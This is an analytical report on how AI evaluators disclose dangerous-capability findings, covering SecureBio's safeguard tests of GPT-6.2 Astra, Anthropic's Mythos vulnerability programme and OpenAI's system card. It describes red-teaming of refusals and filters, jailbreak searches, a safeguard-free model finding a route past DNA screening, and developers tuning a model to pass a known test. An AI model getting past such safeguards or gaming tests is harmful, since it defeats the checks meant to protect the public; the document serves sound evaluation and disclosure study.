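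| 2. Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and trusted researchers | Detailed methods | Fully specified threat scenarios; detailed interpretation of the results; techniques for drawing out a model's full ability |
| 3. Only those who need the information to manage the risk | Training data; private test questions | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Under these tiers, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. For example, a public report might normally say that a test covered virology, but if the result was alarming, the evaluator might say only that it covered biology.

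The Forum gives conflicting advice about naming publicly available models that have weak safeguards. It wants evaluators to name any publicly available model so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but it also tells them not to publish the name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The second rule is safer while the weakness remains, because the developer can fix it without the public's help.

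The Forum lets evaluators share a weakness more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Both conditions resemble rules in software security, but 12 months is about four times as long as the 90 days Google's Project Zero allows. The Forum's deadline also puts less pressure on the developer because it only permits evaluators to share the weakness, whereas Project Zero publishes when its deadline passes.

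The time limit is also harder to justify in biology. Software deadlines are based on the assumption that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, at least by switching the product off. If a model still gives out dangerous instructions after a year, telling the public how to ask for them does not protect anyone. The limit makes most sense if the developer has withdrawn the model by then.

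According to the Forum, some experts want evaluators to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they find that it has one. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon, its answers should contain little that an attacker could use. Readers also have a particular need to check such a claim, because a developer may rely on it to release a model with few safeguards even though the low score only reflects weak testing.

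This argument is sound for the model's answers and the testing methods, but not for the answer key. Experts wrote the key, so it is just as dangerous when the model answers incorrectly. Under this argument, evaluators who find a dangerous ability may also publish only the overall level of risk, which leaves readers with little evidence for the finding. Missing evidence is easier to accept for an alarming finding than for a reassuring one, because a false alarm usually leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a false reassurance could lead to a disaster. But unnecessary safeguards still keep scientists from using a helpful tool, so somebody outside the company should be able to check alarming findings too.

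### What readers need to judge a score

McCaslin and colleagues published their standard, STREAM, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The type of attacker; what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability |
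| Test design and grading | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far graders agreed |
| Drawing out ability | 3 | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; the prompts and tools |
| The model's performance | 3 | Average and best scores; the margin of error; the number of runs |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there was no human comparison |
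| Interpretation | 5 | The overall judgment on risk; what evidence would overturn it; any notable disagreement about it |

A report receives one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The total measures only how well the developer has explained the tests, so a clear report could get full marks even if the tests were poor or the model was very dangerous.

Several criteria make it harder to explain away a bad result. For full marks, a developer must say which scores would count as evidence of danger and whether it chose them before running the test. A developer that sets no threshold in advance can see a score of 65% and then set the threshold at 70%. In one invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The developer registers in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill.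 A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has it, because picking the right answer is easier than helping someone in a laboratory.

McCaslin and colleagues also want the model's best score reported alongside its average, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In another of their examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. If the danger line were 60%, a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know the model had crossed it.

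Under STREAM, developers lose no marks for leaving hazardous details out of a public report if they show them to an independent party. This exception matters most for the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. STREAM gives full marks only if a developer describes its prompts, tools and computing limits in detail, but the Frontier Model Forum keeps most such techniques within trusted networks and suggests that public reports give only general principles or the number of hours spent.

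McCaslin and colleagues have the better argument, because the number of hours spent testing is a poor measure of quality. A skilled team might get more out of a model in a day than a weak team gets in a month. Independent confirmation can cover the few techniques that would really help an attacker. But the independent party has to be free to speak publicly, and the obvious candidate in the United States, the government's testing centre, no longer publishes its research.

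### Openness as the default

Government institutes have favoured more openness. AISI recorded that an international network of these institutes had listed the question of what evaluators should share as unresolved. The Canadian AI Safety Institute answered it in the post that ISED published, which AISI later summed up as "a case for maximum transparency".

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish as much as possible by default and make a deliberate decision about anything they withhold. It expects them to withhold dangerous datasets, jailbreak methods and some test questions, but it still wants them to explain how they built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. It also wants them to work out what a reader could infer from any information about a jailbreak before they publish it. ISED lists conflicts of interest among the things evaluators should always disclose.

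In practice this produces much the same list as the industry's tiers, so the default matters mainly in doubtful cases. Suppose an evaluator gives a model an unusual combination of ordinary research tools and can't tell whether describing the combination would help an attacker. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, the description stays within trusted networks until someone is confident that publishing it would be safe, while under the Canadian approach, the evaluator publishes it unless there is reason to think doing so could enable misuse.

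The cautious default suits information about pathogens, which can't be made secret again once it is published. It is harder to defend for information about how testers ran an experiment, because omitting those details can hide careless work. The default also benefits the Forum's members, since a company that publishes less gives its critics less to work with. The members may still be right about particular hazards, but they should have to say what kind of hazard justifies each omission.

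### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an example of how much an evaluator can safely publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and sent the company preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December, separately from OpenAI's system card.

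The first version that SecureBio tested scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. That was about three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the human experts' score of 21.6%. The new model also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model did not show a distinct increase in biological ability.

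These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what the model knows, not how much help the public would get from it. They also make it hard for OpenAI to claim that the model lacks expert-level knowledge of virology. OpenAI therefore has to justify releasing the model by its safeguards, so readers most need evidence about those safeguards.

SecureBio also had the model rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, exceeding the published results in some cases. In another set of tasks, the model had to find ways around the screening that DNA manufacturers use. The same version scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra had scored without safeguards.

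OpenAI protects the model with two layers, trained refusals and separate filters called classifiers. SecureBio tested the layers separately on the screening tasks.

| Version | Trained refusals | Filters | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased version without safeguards | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early version | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Revised version | On | Off | 100% |
| Versions with full public safeguards | On | On | 100% |

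The early version's result was surprising because previous OpenAI models at the same stage had refused every request with their filters off. In some of the cases not counted as refusals, the model redirected its help to a harmless input, which SecureBio thought reduced the danger without removing it. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the revised version, apparently with the 6 November updates.

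The full public safeguards had blocked every request, so an evaluator with access only to the finished product would not have noticed the fault. It still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for approved scientists. If the filters missed one dangerous request in 100, then 100 of every 10,000 such requests would reach the model. The early version would answer about 98 of them, while a version that refused 99% would answer one. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but wording that gets past the filters may also get past the model.

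OpenAI had restored the safeguard, but the model still had the underlying knowledge. Four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. For disclosure purposes, the fix was like a software patch, because it made the published finding much less useful to attackers, who learned that a version they could never use had once failed to refuse. The finding also showed other developers that trained refusals can disappear from one model to the next while filters hide the loss.

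SecureBio could publish the failure 33 days after first reporting it, sooner than the 12 months that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for an unpatched weakness. It did not have to print the requests or the model's answers, because the refusal rates and a general description of the test were enough to explain the problem.

A 100% refusal rate on a test can overstate how reliably a model refuses. If a model refused all 100 independent requests in a test, its true refusal rate on similar requests could still be as low as about 97%. An attacker would also choose wordings that the test does not contain. A developer that knows which test its model failed could fix the model for that test alone. To guard against this, SecureBio gives developers summary scores, forbids them to train on its tests, and regularly checks models against a second set of tasks that it shares with nobody.

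A safeguard can also block legitimate use, just as a faulty software patch can stop a computer from working. A model that refused every question about biology would be safe but useless to biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test for this problem, with one set of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest scorer answered 75%. Developers can evidently make models refuse some dangerous requests without blocking most legitimate science.

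SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* disclosed that a version of the model without safeguards had found a way past certain DNA screening systems, though an attacker would find it inconvenient to carry out. This finding is harder to handle because, although OpenAI can teach its model not to explain the method, the gap is in other companies' software. The makers of that software need the details in private, as they did in the Paraphrase Project. The public account withheld the method but revealed that one exists, which is a small attention hazard.

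### Who controls the report

OpenAI might have preferred that readers not learn about the 2.1% figure, but SecureBio's rules don't allow a developer to redact results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. The developer may read a report before publication and point out confidential business information for removal. SecureBio normally publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the company cannot present the results out of context.

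SecureBio withholds hazardous information and tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It decides what is hazardous by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or by checking whether the information falls within BioTIER's set of questions that models should refuse. The BioTIER check is sensible because evaluators shouldn't publish information that models should refuse to provide.

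The ban on redacting unflattering results puts some of the same pressure on AI developers to fix problems that the threat of publication puts on software vendors. OpenAI could expect an unflattering result to appear soon after launch, whether or not it had fixed the problem, unless the details were too dangerous to publish. But it may have revised the model for other reasons, and one case can't show how much the prospect of publication mattered. A better test would be a serious weakness that the developer disputes or has not fixed.

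SecureBio presents these rules as its way of meeting AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that it helped write. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025 and comes with a checklist. Transluce, another evaluator, founded and chairs the network behind the standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and control over its own analysis, and for how it explains its methods and protects sensitive information. SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against the standard.

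*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. The question on the checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the test, so someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

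Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the tested company from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. SecureBio's own rules forbid control by any AI developer and payment that depends on the results, although SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften a report without being asked, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model. This objection is harder to answer, since a ban on redaction protects only what the evaluator chooses to write. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the network behind AEF-1, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after unwelcome findings. Neither would oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator back, so a developer's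 choice of evaluators also deserves scrutiny.

The letter would let companies redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It would also set a time limit on redaction so that a company couldn't delay a report indefinitely. The permitted grounds cover two very different reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic, which also uses SecureBio as an evaluator, gives outside evaluators deeper access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions about material the public can't see.

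Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph would have helped a terrorist or a rival company. Evaluators could label each omission with its reason at almost no risk. Readers could then also tell when the reason no longer applies, since trade secrets lose their value as models age and jailbreaks lose most of theirs after a patch, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

### Models that nobody can recall

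OpenAI could patch GPT-6.2 Astra because it had not yet released the model and would later run it on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has the same chance before release, but not afterwards. Anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without filters, train it further to weaken its refusals, and ignore any safer version that comes out later. A published weakness can therefore be exploited for as long as people keep their copies, and waiting 12 months to disclose it achieves little. An evaluator who finds one after release has to treat it more like a dangerous fact about a pathogen, and report the general risk without the method. This makes testing before release more important, and McCaslin and colleagues consider thorough reporting especially critical for open-weight models because developers often can't reverse the decision to release them. SecureBio also warns that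 even the best safeguards on closed models give little practical security if people can freely download an equally capable model that answers the same questions.

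## Claude Mythos Preview: software flaws found faster than they are fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. The company considered the model too dangerous to release to the public, but gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

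Programmers can patch the individual flaws a model finds, but not its general ability to hack. Anthropic in effect applied coordinated disclosure to an ability by equipping defenders first and delaying a wider release. The plan works only if defenders fix enough flaws in that time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months.

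### Who could use the model

The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered free use of the model worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

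Anthropic published statistics and a few examples of flaws that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) largely approves of the restricted release, because security experts have for years wanted companies to handle dangerous findings this way.

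In May, Anthropic corrected a fault in the arrangement by changing its rules to let partners share their findings more widely. Many products share the same components, so a flaw that a partner found in its own software might also have endangered companies outside the project. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had been pressing for this change in private. Quartz (2026) reports public pressure too, including a letter in which US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

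About 150 more organisations joined in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. When a filter detects a request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead. Vetted defenders could use the same underlying model without that restriction, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of request, and found none. But Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

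Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

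Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest patches, but they cannot give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or a security alert. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of more direct access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest pair of models, which follows the same pattern. The public gets Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations get the same model with fewer safeguards.

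### From candidate to publication

Anthropic's partners repair the flaws they find in their own products. When Anthropic finds flaws in open-source projects, it has to report them to the maintainers, the people who look after each program, often as volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard shows how many flaws have reached each step of this process (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | What happens | Total by 2 November 2026 |
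|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A Claude model reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside check | One of six security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity | 6,376 checked, of which 6,009 were real |
| Report | The maintainers receive a private report | 5,087 |
| Reply | The maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Patch | The maintainers release a fix | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped the outside check and went directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. These reports arrive sooner but may include false alarms.

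Anthropic's rules for 2026 follow the software industry's usual 90-day deadline, and maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If a patch arrives before the deadline, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose it after seven days.

The policy's wording is less clear than this. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic promises details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", in one passage, but a 45-day wait after the patch in another. Anthropic may mean that a short notice comes first and the full details later. The version for 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, has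 shorter periods but keeps both passages.

### What a hash proves

Anthropic published hash commitments for flaws that it could not yet describe. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint, or to find a second document with the same fingerprint. Anthropic can therefore publish the fingerprint now and the document once a patch exists. Anyone can then run the document through the same function and check that the result matches.

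By 2 November Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 of these hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each one is computed from a file that contains the project's name, the location of the flaw, a technical description and steps to reproduce it. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainers have the report, it also shows the flaw's severity, but does not name the project until the disclosure period ends. Unlike Project Zero's early notices, the ledger therefore gives attackers no hint about where to look, but it also does not warn the other companies that will have to pass on the patch.

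A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash, so the company can't read about someone else's discovery in June and claim to have made it in April. But the hash doesn't prove that the file describes a real flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in Anthropic's technical account of its tests, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that the hidden files "could be empty".

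Outsiders also can't tell from the hashes how many different flaws they represent, because two descriptions of the same flaw have unrelated hashes. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, largely because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another. Outsiders could not have detected these duplicates themselves.

The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash. A sceptic should rely instead on the date of the first independent copy of the ledger that contains the hash.

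A dishonest company could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries on the ledger, where outsiders can count them. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry early, outsiders can't tell from the entry what the mistake was.

A hash also doesn't hide anything people can guess. Suppose the testers of the invented dairy network had hashed the sentence "The flaw is on line 40 of the login program". An attacker could hash the same sentence with every possible line number until one matched. This wouldn't work on a detailed technical report, because it contains too much unpredictable text.

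### How much had been fixed

As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. The table covers the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

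| Date | Flaws counted | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical severity | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 2 November | All severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

These two rows count different kinds of flaw, so they don't show that patching slowed down. Both shares are also incomplete measures of how well maintainers are coping. At least 3,491 of the 5,087 reports went out after 22 May, so some maintainers had had little time to respond. Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Some of the unchecked reports must be false alarms, which will never get a patch.

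The figures also overstate progress. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but users remain exposed until they install it.

Between May and November, the backlog of candidates that Anthropic had not reported grew from about 21,400 to 32,900, as the number of candidates rose by almost 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. The comparison is rough because some candidates are mistakes and Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its reports. But outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of the reports had come through those firms. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many real flaws were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

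Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and produced several dozen other findings. People still have to confirm each flaw, explain it, and write and test a patch.

### A quick fix at the back of a long queue

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Patching a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks on average. That average presumably covers only finished patches, which leaves out the slowest cases, but even at two weeks per flaw, a backlog builds when many reports arrive at once.

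Suppose a volunteer gets ten serious reports on the same day and spends two weeks on each in turn. The first patch is ready on day 14 and the last on day 140. Only six are ready within 90 days, even though no single flaw was hard to fix. A deadline can hurry a company that has been ignoring a report, but this volunteer would still not have enough time to meet it.

Organisations with more staff cope better. Early in 2026, while Anthropic was still checking its first findings in Firefox, Mozilla, the browser's maker, encouraged it to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla later fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used a weaker Claude model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own software and did not have to go through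 volunteers.

The assumption that flaws will be fixed quickly therefore still holds for many companies, but it is much weaker for small open-source projects, which companies build into their own products. AI can also reduce the backlog of unfixed flaws by writing patches. Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. In August it announced a fund of $35 million in credits for its models, for organisations that help secure open-source software.

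Slower reporting is also risky, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, and someone else may find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the main reason for shortening the company's deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days if the severity is high or critical, and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic will also publish full details 30 days after a patch, down from 45.

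How much a shorter disclosure deadline helps depends on how often others find the same flaws, and Anthropic gives no figure. The higher estimate in a 2017 study by Herr, Schneier and Morris was that 20% of flaws had a second discoverer within a year. At a steady rate, a flaw would have about a 5% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days and a 2% chance within 30, so shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would make little difference. If AI had raised the yearly rate to 80%, the chances would be about 33% and 12%, and the case for a 30-day deadline would be much stronger.

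The volunteer with ten reports, however, would finish only two within 30 days, or three with a two-week extension. Publishing the other seven would reveal unpatched flaws to attackers. Anthropic says it will work out separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, but an overloaded volunteer may need the same flexibility. The shorter deadline is safest when the report comes with a working patch and few other reports are waiting.

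Users also have less time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, and the model built a working exploit without help. This used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. Attackers with a similar model could start building an exploit as soon as a patch appears, so withholding the technical details for another 30 or 45 days mainly stops people who have no such model.

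### Could outsiders check the claims?

Carlini and colleagues accepted that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. Garrity found it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws in April when its research cited a standard public catalogue entry for only one. About three weeks after the dashboard opened in May, he found that it still showed just 27 fixed flaws and had received no real updates. Ten findings were past the 90-day deadline, and 168 more would reach it within a month.

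By November the ledger had grown and included the catalogued flaw that Garrity had found missing. But Anthropic acknowledged on 16 November that it still had not published some serious flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay was defensible because publishing on time could have exposed users of unpatched programs. But it also shows that the 90-day limit was less strict than Project Zero's, and that outsiders could not rely on it to make the evidence public.

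Anthropic's best answer is that outsiders saw some of the evidence. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that AISI tested the model itself and found it more capable than earlier ones. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, although Anthropic had hired them.

The evidence on severity is weaker. In May, reviewers agreed that a flaw was high or critical in only 62% of the cases the model had rated that way. The dashboard's November figures implied 96%, but they covered only findings that reached the ledger, so they may leave out many that reviewers rejected or downgraded.

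Critics could also ask whether weaker models would have found the same flaws. If so, withholding Mythos Preview from the public would have given defenders less extra time. Anthropic's earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found serious flaws in almost everything the company tested. Garrity also notes that another group, AISLE, had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

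Anyone can try a weaker model on the examples that Anthropic has published, but success is hard to interpret. A tester who points the model at the faulty piece of code has already done much of the search. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. The weaker model may also have had access to a description of the flaw. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions. A fair comparison would give both models the same unexamined programs and the same budget.

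*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's other answer, which is that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these were not 181 ways to break into a real browser. But the gap between the models supports restricting Mythos Preview even if weaker models can find many of the same flaws. It does not support keeping the flaws themselves secret for long, because a skilled attacker could find one with a weaker model and build the exploit by hand.

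### HAWK, a broken design that nobody had deployed

Anthropic could say much more about a flaw that Mythos Preview found in HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys.

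Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Anthropic published the attack in July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk. Publication let other cryptographers check the result and look for the same weakness in related designs. Keeping the attack secret could have led governments and companies to adopt a broken scheme.

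If companies had already built HAWK into their products, they would have needed time to replace it before the attack became public, perhaps much longer than 90 days. The case is a good precedent for publishing flaws in designs that people can still abandon. It offers little guidance on whether to publish a new way to make a virus more dangerous, because the people the virus could infect cannot opt out of the risk.

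## Biology and hacking in the same system card: GPT-6.2

Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK because no user depended on the scheme, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat an equally striking result in biology. It is fairer to compare how one company reports biological and hacking dangers for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

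The GPT-6.2 system card spends 16 pages on its biology and chemistry tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes detailed descriptions of several. We would expect less detail if the two fields had opposite norms, with frankness about hacking and caution about biology. The differences between the fields are narrower than their reputations suggest, and danger explains only some of them.

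### Different ratings need different evidence

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model was rated High in biology if it could substantially help a novice make a known biological threat. A model was rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

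These ratings affect how strong the test evidence needs to be. OpenAI accepts that the models have reached the top level for hacking, so flaws in those tests would at most mean that the company was too cautious. Its biology rating implies that the models fall short of the top level. If the biology tests are poor, the models may be more dangerous than OpenAI thinks.

The card's layout reflects this difference.

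| | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High | Critical |
| Levels with their own group of tests | High and Critical | Critical only |
| Further tests for information only | Yes | Yes |

Biology gets an extra group of tests, probably because GPT-6 Astra had already been rated Critical for hacking in September. OpenAI therefore had little reason to check whether Astra's successor had reached the lower level in hacking.

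OpenAI also names its biology tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life sciences research, lists eight of them and gives hacking a single heading, as is natural for a biology model. Still, one of the eight names refers to a coronavirus and the kind of experiment involved, while the Frontier Model Forum would let an evaluator with an alarming result say only that a test covered biology.

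Anthropic had reported its biology evaluations in some detail a year earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an outside index of AI companies, recorded that Anthropic described its testing set-up, its comparisons with people or other models, and the scores that would rule a danger in or out.

### What OpenAI describes and what it withholds

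Three of the new biology tests in the GPT-6.2 card involve ordinary or harmless research. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results from 2025 or 2026 that they had not yet made public.

Readers can understand this test, and see how small it is, without seeing any of the experiments. If OpenAI simply counted each prediction as right or wrong, a model that got 15 of the 21 right could plausibly have an accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 86% on similar experiments. The test could therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from a coin toss. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, which seems fair.

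In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. One score measures how accurate the method's predictions are, and a separate grade measures how novel the method is. OpenAI tests the model's scientific creativity because it could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

Sequitur Research ran the third test, which takes place in a simulated laboratory. The model has to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and check the results, with no human guidance once it has begun. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulated laboratory is advanced and well equipped, so a good score would not show that the model could do the same in a garage.

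A fourth exercise dealt with dangerous biology, and OpenAI treated it very differently. It gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to try to get sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this task and struggles to combine known ideas into new threats. The company explained that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

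There is reason to withhold the details of a test even when the model did badly on it. The experts chose the prompts and judged the answers, so their notes could reveal which ideas they consider promising. Unlike the details of a software flaw, those notes would not become safe to publish after a patch.

### Hacking benchmarks and simulated networks

A second comparison uses tests from outside the card. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two public benchmarks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working exploits. The table compares these benchmarks with AISI's Zero Energy network, SecureBio's virology test and the pandemic experts' exercise.

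| Test | Model | Source of the tasks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Private questions | Human experts | About 61%; experts 21.6% |
| Pandemic experts' exercise | GPT-6.2 Astra | Private prompts | Experts' own judgment | A verdict in words |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | Known software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%; older model 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | Known software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4%; older model 30.3% |
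| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | A network built for testing | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 12 runs; older model none |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also completed 11 runs on Zero Energy before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Without mention of the fault, "11 of 12" would suggest that the model had failed once. Even 12 successes out of 12 leave some doubt, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would get that result in about one of every 20 sets of 12 runs.

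Across the card and these tests, there are four differences between the fields:

- Biology has an additional group of tests in the card.
- The virology questions are private, while two of the three hacking tests use known flaws.
- SecureBio compares the model with human experts, while OpenAI and AISI compare it with an older model.
- OpenAI withheld the detailed findings of one biology exercise.

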